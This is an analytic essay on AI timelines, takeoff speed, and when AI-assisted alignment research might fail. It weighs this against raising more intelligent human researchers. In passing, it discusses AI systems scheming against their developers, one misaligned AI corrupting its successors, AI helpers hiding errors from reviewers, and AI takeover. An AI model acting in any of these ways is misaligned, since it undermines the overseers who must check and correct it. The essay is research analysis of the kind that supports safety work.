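In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers directly about superintelligence, and 12.7% of them put it more than 25 years away, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). This figure deserves little weight because it is a share of people rather than a probability, and it comes from a small sample in which 5.9% think superintelligence already exists.

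### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen thinks that forecasts like the AI Futures Project's are far too confident. In the *FAQ* he objects, for example, to putting the chance of AGI within 15 years above 80%. He starts from the view that nobody has a strong reason to expect AGI at any particular time, so the default should be to expect a very long and uncertain wait. A confident short timeline would need strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas they need, and he doubts that either of the usual arguments provides it.

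The usual evidence for short forecasts is AI's rapid improvement. Benson-Tilsen attributes most of this to the huge quantity of human work in the training data. He argues that AI systems copy the results of human thinking, so they are skilled roughly where people have left many examples. They still need many more examples than people do to learn something new, and they are worse at coming up with good new concepts. He grants that other things contributed, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) and the speed of computers. But if copying explains most of the improvement, then it is weak evidence that AI companies have found the ingredients of general intelligence.

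People also argue that AI now speeds up AI research. Benson-Tilsen replies that AI mainly speeds up coding, which is not what limits the most important research. He doubts that AI will soon make that research ten times faster.

His conclusion is more moderate than this might suggest. He thinks recent progress justifies a substantial shift towards short timelines, though not as far as 90% within ten years. To illustrate less confident views he uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year if it has not arrived yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of still waiting after t years is

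(1 − h)ᵗ.

If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, there is a 36% chance that it will not have arrived after 20 years, 21% after 30 and 13% after 40. At 10% a year, which he calls extremely aggressive, those chances fall to 12%, 4% and about 1%. The higher rate implies a 79% chance of AGI within 15 years, almost exactly the level of confidence he criticises.

### How the argument fares against 2026

Several readers of the *FAQ* disagreed. One pointed to developments since Benson-Tilsen first set out his case in 2023, including AI systems that prove new theorems and Claude Opus 5's jump in score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The reader thought the case against AI's ability to reason about new concepts was now somewhat weaker. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much scepticism about theorem proving, puzzles of that kind or computer hacking.

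That answer is partly fair, but more recent mathematical results are harder to explain as copying. In October 2026 OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says that some of the others could contain errors, but the proofs were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning might account for them, since a model can practise mathematics indefinitely when a computer marks the answers. But an explanation that also covers research mathematics gives much less reason to expect progress to stop short of general intelligence.

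Benson-Tilsen's point about new concepts holds up better. Most proofs answer a question that somebody has already asked, and they often use known tools. Finding a new way for machines to learn might be more like inventing a branch of mathematics, and even a large number of AI proofs is only weak evidence that AI can do that. But AI research shares some of the features that made mathematics so suitable for AI. For example, developers can train a small model in a new way and soon measure whether it learned better.

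The evidence from AI research is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. If that holds up, it undercuts the claim that AI helps only with coding. But all the tasks had answers that the testers could verify. When Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two open-ended research questions, the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. Nobody knows how much AI speeds up coding, either. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times, whereas a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

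Another reader agreed that AI lacks something but denied that supplying it requires a great discovery. The reader argued that reinforcement learning already creates skills no human demonstrated, and that AI still needs to set its own training tasks. The reader expects models to do this by about 2031 and then start building their successors without help. But each round would be slow because it involves training a new model, and finding a way to improve quickly might take many years. Benson-Tilsen found parts of this plausible. If the reader is right, AI could automate its own development by the early 2030s with a good deal of time still left before superintelligence.

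A collapse in investment could also delay AGI. One reader argued that the current pace of AI development is unsustainable and will have to slow. Benson-Tilsen thinks a market correction is plausible but doubts that it would slow AGI research by much. His doubt weakens his own side of the argument, but he is probably right. A crash might add a few years, while raising more intelligent researchers would take decades.

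Benson-Tilsen makes a good case against being 95% sure of superintelligence by 2045, but a weaker case that it will probably take longer. A missing idea might turn up in any year, and more people are now looking for it, with more money and more help from AI systems, than ever before. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, yet only 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Many of those who think a discovery is needed apparently expect it fairly soon.

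### A range for 30 years

| Basis | Still waiting in late 2046 | Late 2056 | Late 2066 | Waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead's forecast, if the remaining chance halves every five years after 2035 | 4% | 1% | under 1% | Automated coder |
| Halstead's forecast, if the yearly chance is 3% after 2035 | 14% | 10% | 8% | Automated coder |
| Hazard rate of 10% | 12% | 4% | 1% | AGI, in Benson-Tilsen's sense |
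| Hazard rate of 5% | 36% | 21% | 13% | AGI, in Benson-Tilsen's sense |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 67% | 52% | 39% | Agreement that AGI exists |

If AI development is unrestrained, a reasonable range for the chance that 30 years remain is about 5% to 50%. The table's lowest figure is for an automated coder, which would arrive somewhat before superintelligence. Its highest comes from a panel that did not assume unrestrained development and has recently underestimated progress. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate would probably be above this range, since he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at only around 20%, but that figure may partly reflect some hope of a pause.

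A small calculation with invented inputs shows where most of the spread comes from. Let s be the probability that today's methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough for superintelligence. If they are enough, suppose there is only a 2% chance that the wait lasts 30 years, to allow for wars and other disasters. If they are not, suppose the missing idea and everything that has to follow it have a 2% chance of arriving each year, which leaves a 55% chance after 30 years. Then

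P(30 years left) = 0.02s + 0.55(1 − s).

Someone who is 90% sure that today's methods are enough gets 7%, someone who is evenly split gets about 28%, and someone who is 90% sure that they are not gets 50%. Doubling the yearly chance to 4% lowers the evenly split figure to 16%, so around 20% seems a sensible middle estimate. Moving the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2030 changes these figures by almost nothing. Most of the range comes from disagreement about whether AI companies already have the main ideas they need.

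## Why might AI assistance fail mostly when time is short?

A year more or less can matter a great deal to AI-assisted alignment, though it hardly matters to raising more intelligent researchers, which takes at least 32 years. Most AI-assisted work has to happen during takeoff, the period between AI that matches human researchers and superintelligence. Earlier systems are too weak to do much of the research, and after takeoff it comes too late. If takeoff lasts six months, AI helpers have about six months to finish the research. Speed could make them fail in several ways, though some of these have little to do with when AI arrives.

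### The useful period could be very short

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats lack of time as an extremely serious way to fail. Developers might get an AI to safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts, but not get enough of it done before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, leads to catastrophe.

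The alignment supplement to *AI 2040* suggests two boundaries for the useful period, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out. The period opens when AI is able enough to automate both AI research and the technical safety work. It closes at the most capable AI that people can still control, meaning that they can prevent it from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, without precautions so expensive that its work is no longer worth having. If these two levels of AI are g years apart at today's pace, and progress speeds up by a factor of s, the period lasts

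g / s years.

A one-year gap shrinks to four months if progress is three times as fast, and to about five weeks if it is ten times as fast. AI may also become able to do the safety work only when progress is already extremely fast, if that work needs conceptual research and AI is much worse at such research than at improving AI.

One objection is that AI helpers would speed up alignment research too. Carlsmith wants them mainly for this reason, because human researchers are too slow and too few to keep up with automated work on AI's abilities. If everything sped up equally, a short takeoff would contain as much alignment research as a long one.

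But people would not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI research effort matches human research effort, AI effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5%. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The *AI 2040* supplement also predicts that human understanding would become the bottleneck, because developers would have to hold back smarter AIs until people had checked their research.

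A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Let c be the months of checking and experiments that AI cannot shorten, w the months that everything else would take at human speed, and s the speed-up from AI. The job then takes

c + w / s months.

If c is 12 months, w is 240 months and the speed-up is 30-fold, the total is 20 months. Doubling the speed-up saves only four more months, and no speed-up gets the total below 12. A five-year takeoff would therefore be long enough even if AI made the rest of the work only five times faster, but a six-month takeoff would be too short at any speed-up. So the argument from takeoff is strong if c is large and weak if AI can also take over most of the checking.

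### Racing developers may spend less on safety

A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to use its AI labour to make AI more capable. The supplement assumes a fairly favourable version of this problem, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months. It recommends using most of that lead to pause for safety work. Even so, misaligned AI taking over is "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan. The supplement predicts that real companies will act less reasonably, making their systems more capable too quickly and letting AI take over running the project without ever deciding that it should.

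A lead gives a company roughly the same amount of calendar time whatever the speed of takeoff. A company three months ahead can pause for about three months before its rival catches up. In a ten-year takeoff, it would have had years of help from AI anyway. In a six-month takeoff, those three months are a large part of all the time it will ever get, and using them means giving up the lead. An agreement between rivals would remove much of the pressure to hurry. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the US–China deal in *AI 2040* as a way for both countries to take the time they need without worrying that the other will cut corners.

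The evidence for this mechanism is mostly informed guesses about how companies will behave. Their ability to automate safety work is less uncertain, since *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many of the tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering. The mechanism depends more on how much of their AI labour they assign to safety, and there is little public data on that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. A company can evidently shift compute to AI labour very quickly, but the figure does not separate safety from other research.

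Racing is especially relevant to the hedge because it probably also makes AI arrive earlier. It could both take labour away from safety and leave enhanced children less time to grow up.

### Methods have less time to prove themselves

A safety method that works on one AI may fail on a more capable one, so a careful developer would test it on each generation before building the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that bigger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful AI. The paper adds that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

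Training an AI from scratch currently takes months. If each generation took three months, a one-year takeoff would have only four generations, while a six-year takeoff would have 24, each about a sixth as large an advance. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think developers could find ways around long training runs. That would allow smaller, more frequent advances, but people would have less time to study each one.

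A faster takeoff clearly leaves less time for testing. It is much less clear how much this raises the chance of failure, because nobody knows how often a method that works on one generation of AI will fail on the next. If good methods usually carry over, four tests might be enough.

### An early arrival finds a younger field

Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith worries that this will make it hard to automate. Developers have few examples of good alignment research to train an AI on, and few experts who can judge what it produces. Another 30 years of ordinary human research would probably produce more of both. It might also settle some of the basic questions without AI help.

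This mechanism depends on when AI arrives, so it supports the correlation even if takeoff is equally fast in every future. But Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect the opposite. If AI that can automate research arrives soon, it will probably be built in much the same way as current models, and he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, or secretly working against their developers to gain power. An AI built decades later by an unfamiliar method might be more dangerous to rely on.

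He wrote that in 2025 about models much weaker than today's, so it is less reassuring now. Over a few years the two effects might roughly cancel out. Over 30 years the growth of the field seems likely to matter more, unless funding and interest disappear because AI is taking so long.

### Takeoff and arrival are different things

The case for the correlation is easy to overstate because "short time" can mean either a short takeoff or an early arrival. Let A be the number of years until AI matches human researchers, and D the length of takeoff in years. Time left is

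T = A + D.

AI assistance mostly needs D to be long. Enhancement needs A + D to exceed its lead time, which is 32 years on the short estimates and 50 on the middle ones. Stretching takeoff from one year to ten could let AI assistance succeed, but it would give enhanced children only nine more years.

The table gives an example of each combination. It uses the middle estimate for enhancement, which produces usable results in 2076.

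| | Fast takeoff (1 year) | Slow takeoff (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival: AI matches researchers in 2030** | Superintelligence in 2031. Neither AI helpers nor enhanced people have enough time. | Superintelligence in 2040. AI helpers have ten years, but strongly enhanced people are still children or not yet born. |
| **Late arrival: AI matches researchers in 2080** | Superintelligence in 2081. AI helpers have one year, but enhanced people have already had time to do the work. | Superintelligence in 2090. Both have time. |

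In the early and fast case, the objection to the hedge is right, because AI assistance and enhancement both fail for lack of time. Carlsmith broadly supports cautious work on enhancing humans, but he thinks it would need too much restraint if timelines are short and takeoff is fairly fast. He allows that it might still be the only way.

The early and slow case is bad for the hedge, and *AI 2040* recommends something close to it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the proposed deal would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 rather than within a few years. According to the AI Futures Project, people would then have many years to work with AIs of roughly human level. That would be excellent for AI assistance. But if AI assistance failed anyway, the enhanced researchers would not be ready to replace it, because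 even the shortest estimate for strong enhancement ends in 2058.

Copying human brains into computers is one kind of human enhancement that might fit into a slow takeoff. The *AI 2040* supplement guesses, with great uncertainty, that pretty powerful AIs could make this possible within three to five years, given an enormous effort that might eventually cost trillions of dollars. Carlsmith points out that the copies would not have to grow up or think at biological speed. But the supplement calls this "almost hopeless" for a company with a lead of a year or less, and copying brains would not help a programme to raise children.

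Raising more intelligent researchers is most useful as a hedge when AI arrives late and takeoff is fast. On the middle estimates, enhanced people would start work in about 2066, roughly 14 years before AI matched human researchers in the example. They would also be most needed in this case, because AI helpers would have little time to work. If AI arrived late but takeoff was slow, enhanced people would still be ready, but AI assistance would be less likely to need replacing.

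Suppose AI assistance could fail only because takeoff left too little time, and takeoff speed were unrelated to when AI arrived. A funder who learned that AI assistance had failed would then have reason to think takeoff was fast, but would learn almost nothing about whether enhanced children had time to grow up. So the first three mechanisms support the objection only to the extent that early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated.

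### What the models say about speed

Most models of takeoff start with AI that can already do the research, so they leave out when that AI will arrive. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives some of the best-known estimates, with about a 60% chance that AI will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, when both software and computing power were improving, but in the model all the progress comes from better software. If the supply of chips also kept growing, progress would presumably be faster still.

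In the full paper, Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive these figures from four main inputs:

- how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over AI research
- how quickly further improvements become harder to find
- how far software is from its ultimate limits
- how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel

None of the four is a date. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. Davidson has since accepted that the uncertainty about the limits of software is much wider than they assumed, which would give more probability to really dramatic explosions.

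Tom Davidson's earlier report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), measured takeoff from a weaker starting point. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The starting point affects the supposed link between takeoff speed and when human-level AI arrives. If weak AI already helps a lot with research, human-level AI comes sooner, but the period in which AI is useful also starts sooner and may be longer. Human-level AI could therefore arrive early and still be the end of a fairly gradual process.

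Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Suppose one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by a fraction x. On their estimates, this eventually makes AI algorithms more efficient by the same fraction, which in turn adds about 6.5x points to the index. Progress sustains its own acceleration if each point leads to more than one further point, which means

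6.5x > 1, or x > about 15%.

They roughly estimate that x has averaged 9% since early 2025. They get this from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over a gain of 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true average lower than 9%. But they also think x has been rising, so it may now be above its average. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

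This conflicts with Forethought less than it seems to, because Forethought asks what happens once AI has taken over AI research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of AI that still works alongside people. Cunningham and colleagues do put more emphasis on bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. They also expect AI to speed up narrow, easily checked work before it helps with major breakthroughs, so an acceleration might not last long.

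Neither model gives the correlation. A pilot study that METR published in August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, comes a little closer because it collected forecasts of speed by a given date. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. But judging the hedge also requires a forecast of takeoff speed if AI arrives in 2070, which the study does not include.

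### Do early and fast go together?

In the AI Futures Project's simple August model, if coding uplift's excess over 1 took ten months to double instead of five, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030 instead of spring 2028. If the same doubling time continued to govern progress afterwards, takeoff would also last twice as long. Uncertainty about the growth rate could therefore make early arrival and fast takeoff correlated.

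A much lower starting uplift than assumed would also delay the automated coder to 2030, but takeoff would be as fast as in the original version. Two forecasters could therefore agree that the automated coder will arrive in 2030 and still disagree by a factor of two about how long takeoff will last.

The boom in computing power is another reason to think that AI would advance faster if it arrived early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as power supply, probably well within a decade. AI that arrives during the boom can use a rapidly growing stock of chips, while later AI might have to wait for each improvement.

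But a late arrival would have more chips to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where A is now the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. Suppose both start at 1 and somebody finds an algorithm 100 times better. Capability stays at 1 until more chips arrive. If T had already reached 100 before the discovery, capability would jump from 100 to 10,000 at once. Real algorithms do not depend on scale this strongly, but the example shows how a breakthrough that comes late could produce a much faster takeoff than the same breakthrough today.

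A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion feared a different kind of breakthrough, an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Either way, a late discovery could lead to a fast takeoff, because a large stock of chips would already be available by then.

Whether a later arrival of AI means a slower takeoff depends on why AI is late. If AI takes until 2070 because every step is difficult, the steps from human level to superintelligence will probably be difficult too, and takeoff will be slow. If it takes that long because researchers lack one important idea, takeoff could be very fast once somebody finds it. A missing idea is one of the main reasons to expect AI to take 30 years or more even if nobody restrains its development, so takeoff may well be fast in a good share of the futures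 where AI arrives late. Within the next decade, an earlier arrival probably does mean a faster takeoff. The link is much weaker when comparing the next decade with the second half of the century, and the later arrival could even bring the faster takeoff.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this might matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives late enough for enhancement and a 60% chance that takeoff is fast. Suppose also that AI assistance fails in 70% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones. The chance of a late arrival, given that AI assistance has failed, then depends on how arrival time and takeoff speed are related. If they are unrelated, it is still 20%. If takeoff is fast in 70% of early arrivals but only 20% of late ones, it falls to about 14%. If takeoff is fast in 90% of late arrivals and just over half of early ones, it rises to about 24%.

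The objection would be far stronger if AI assistance never failed in a slow takeoff. The chance of a late arrival would then drop below 7%, assuming the same strong link between early arrival and fast takeoff. How much the objection weakens the hedge therefore depends heavily on how often AI assistance fails for reasons that extra time would not fix.

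## Could AI assistance fail and still leave decades?

AI assistance might fail because AI systems can't come up with the new ideas that alignment needs. The same limitation might also stall the companies trying to build superintelligence. That kind of failure would suggest that a lot of time is left, perhaps enough for children enhanced before birth to grow up and work on alignment.

### One missing ability could delay both

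This argument follows fairly directly from views Benson-Tilsen sets out in the *FAQ*, though he does not make it himself. He thinks progress on alignment depends on insightful, creative and careful thinking, and is not held back by a lack of money or other resources. He compares solving the problem in 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in that time. Researchers would have to understand values, creativity and self-modification well enough to put a mind into an unnatural but stable state.

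His case against confident short timelines supplies the rest of the argument, which has three premises:

1. Solving alignment requires new concepts.
2. Building superintelligence also requires new concepts, which nobody has yet.
3. AI systems will stay poor at finding such concepts until somebody builds a very different kind of AI.

If all three are true, AI helpers cannot solve alignment, but they also cannot do much to bring superintelligence closer. People would have to find the missing ideas themselves, and progress would move at roughly the usual speed of human science.

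The rough calculation of the time left gave 30 more years a 2% chance if today's methods are enough for superintelligence, 55% if an idea is missing, and about 28% for someone evenly split between the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI assistance fails in 90% of the futures where an idea is missing and in 40% of the others. Then

Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In the first, AI assistance has a 90% chance of failing, and if it fails, there is a 55% chance that 30 years are left. In the second, those chances are 40% and 2%. Given that AI assistance fails, the probability that 30 years are left is then (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 39%.

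If a funder learned that AI assistance had failed, they should raise their estimate of the hedge's chances, because the probability of having enough time would rise from 28% to 39%.

One complication is that the delay would eventually end. Once somebody found the missing idea, AI might gain the originality it had lacked and be able to help with alignment. AI assistance would then have a second chance, possibly during a very fast takeoff, and would fail for good only if that went wrong too. This doesn't weaken the case for raising more intelligent researchers as a hedge, since they could already be at work by then.

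The other complication is that even an unoriginal AI might shorten the wait for the missing idea. A reader of the *FAQ* pointed out that an AI which learns only slowly could be profitable enough to pay for vast amounts of computing power. Human researchers could use that computing power to run ambitious experiments and quickly scale up anything that worked.

### Trial and error may be enough for superintelligence

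Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. People can often improve something without understanding why it works, by changing it, measuring the result and keeping whatever helps. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, without any concepts. When a reader described an AI that slowly and automatically builds its own successors, Benson-Tilsen himself compared the process to the evolution of humans by natural selection, but guessed that it would be far faster and scarier. If so, AI might reach superintelligence by running an enormous number of experiments, with very little originality.

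Alignment offers much less feedback of this kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish "crisp" research tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that alignment involves many more fuzzy tasks than research on AI's capabilities does, and they worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A developer can usually measure whether a change made a model more capable, but nobody can safely put a superintelligence in a position to do great harm and wait to see whether it does. Alignment researchers therefore have to study weaker models and artificial situations, then judge what the results imply about a superintelligence in real situations.

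A pair of tasks makes the difference clearer:

- **Capabilities:** change how a model is trained so that it solves more programming problems.
- **Alignment:** researchers have trained a small model to deceive them and found a way to catch it. Decide how much this shows about whether the next, far more capable AI is secretly working against its developers.

Suppose an AI produces 100 proposals for each task. For the programming task, the developer can train a small model using each proposal, run the tests and keep the best. No test can identify the right answer to the alignment question, so the developer has to keep whichever answer seems most convincing.

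The formula for choosing among embryos applies here too. If r is the correlation between the score a proposal receives and its true quality, then keeping the best-scoring of n proposals raises true quality, on average, by

r × e(n)

standard deviations. For 100 proposals, e(n) is about 2.5. A good programming test with r = 0.9 gives a gain of about 2.3 standard deviations, while a reviewer's impression with r = 0.1 gives only 0.25. Asking the AI for 10,000 proposals would raise the reviewer's gain to just 0.4. And if human judgement on the task is systematically wrong, r could be negative, so that more proposals would make the chosen answer worse.

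Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar contrast in *If Anyone Builds It*. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before accurate clocks on satellites could have made the answer obvious to anyone. They think alignment needs this rare kind of thinking because a failed attempt could kill everyone, whereas capabilities researchers can be wrong a thousand times and try again.

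### Failures that nobody notices

Developers who knew that their AI helpers had found no solution could at least stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the helpers' work will look sound but contain serious errors. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't catch. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one of their examples, an AI writes a test for hidden scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

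Studies that are each correct can still give false confidence when combined. Suppose that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming AI. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But all ten might rely on the same assumption about how AI minds work. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false and causes every study to miss the scheming, the risk is at least 20%. AI helpers with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions. A developer who believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 would go ahead, and enhanced people would get no extra time.

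Developers could try to get round the difficulty by training AI on tasks that people can check and hoping that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such training is only as good as the existing tests. Developers could also break a hard question into easier parts, but some parts would still need difficult judgements, and nobody has a good method for combining the answers when their errors are related.

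The asymmetry is a reason to expect AI assistance to fail often even when today's methods are enough for superintelligence. Raising the failure rate in those futures from 40% to 80% lowers the chance of 30 years, given failure, from 39% to 30%, only slightly above the 28% the funder started with. The chance would fall below 28% only if AI assistance failed more often when today's methods are enough than when an idea is missing. That could happen if mediocre AI helpers, given several decades, gradually helped people solve alignment. With failure rates of 90% when today's methods are enough and 60% when an idea is missing, the chance of 30 years, given failure, is 23%.

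A belief in trial and error probably hurts the hedge more by shortening the time left in general. If that belief makes someone 80% sure that today's methods are enough, they would see only a 13% chance of having 30 more years, before considering any evidence about AI assistance.

### AI on alignment problems that have a score

The most encouraging test of AI as an alignment researcher so far comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and inventing claims that a source does not support. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and received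 scores on three to five tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues also hid one test for each fault from the agents.

The agents' best method also improved the hidden test score on all ten faults. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

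Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. A separate comparison is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the human ideas made no difference to the results.

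The experiment also gives some evidence about originality. Without a requirement to be novel, the agents mostly reused familiar approaches. For the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their proposals built on one published line of work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty score for that fault rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In a broader audit, the novel method did worse than the ordinary one, though another novel method did much better at reducing power-seeking. So AI can produce unusual training methods when required to, but a new way to remove a known fault is a much smaller achievement than a new understanding of what would make a superintelligence safe.

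Another test came closer to the real plan, in which a weaker AI aligns its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. That score is impressive, but the two models were close in ability and the audit covered only the ten faults.

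In all this work the agents had a score to raise, so it is weak evidence about conceptual alignment research, where the hard part is often deciding what to measure. There is no test for a fault that nobody has thought of, and some faults may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their results therefore support the asymmetry more than they weaken it. But they also suggest a partial remedy, because each good new test that people build turns some fuzzy work into work that AI can do.

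### AI on open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve. The agents were given a central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, so they could not look up the answers. They also ran on Opus 4.8, and had six days, $3,000 of model use per question and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both.

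One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents handled all the engineering, and the graders thought their opening hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents responded badly to disappointing results. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the detection question, it rejected one idea after another based on small experiments, then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

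Benson-Tilsen might have predicted something like this, although poor judgement seems to have been as much of a problem as a lack of originality. The co-authors disagree about the cause. The agents failed at both the question close to alignment and the one that was not, which fits a general weakness better than one specific to alignment, and the case for more time needs the weakness to be general. But Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster progress in AI may not depend on open-ended research of this kind. If it doesn't, the same weakness would hold back alignment without slowing capabilities.

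Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given the detection question, so the result probably isn't specific to one model.

This failure may not last, however, because developers might be able to train agents to stop ignoring useful criticism. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable AI reviewers could drive quick progress by providing the training signal. Nobody knows yet whether the reviewers can recognise good research, since they had only bad papers to judge. AI has improved very quickly at measurable research skills. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a test of reproducing published results in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen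 months later.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies have much more evidence about how their researchers use AI, and two of them published some of it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

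Anthropic's main figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would include identifying the problem and deciding what work the problem needed.

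Both sets of figures show that people hand well-specified work to AI but still choose the questions themselves, which is roughly what the asymmetry predicts. This also gives Benson-Tilsen some support, because if people still have to choose the questions, they limit how fast capabilities can advance. Neither company reports how well AI does conceptual alignment research, so the figures cannot show whether it can. OpenAI does say that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep pace.

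Anthropic also published one of the few figures on how a company divides its AI labour. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. Even so, a 12% share leaves most of the AI labour for making AI more capable.

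There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the companies' measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate its own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also found that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. This matters here because a partial speed-up could bring superintelligence closer without making AI any better at the conceptual side of alignment. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading.

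### Each kind of failure and the time it leaves

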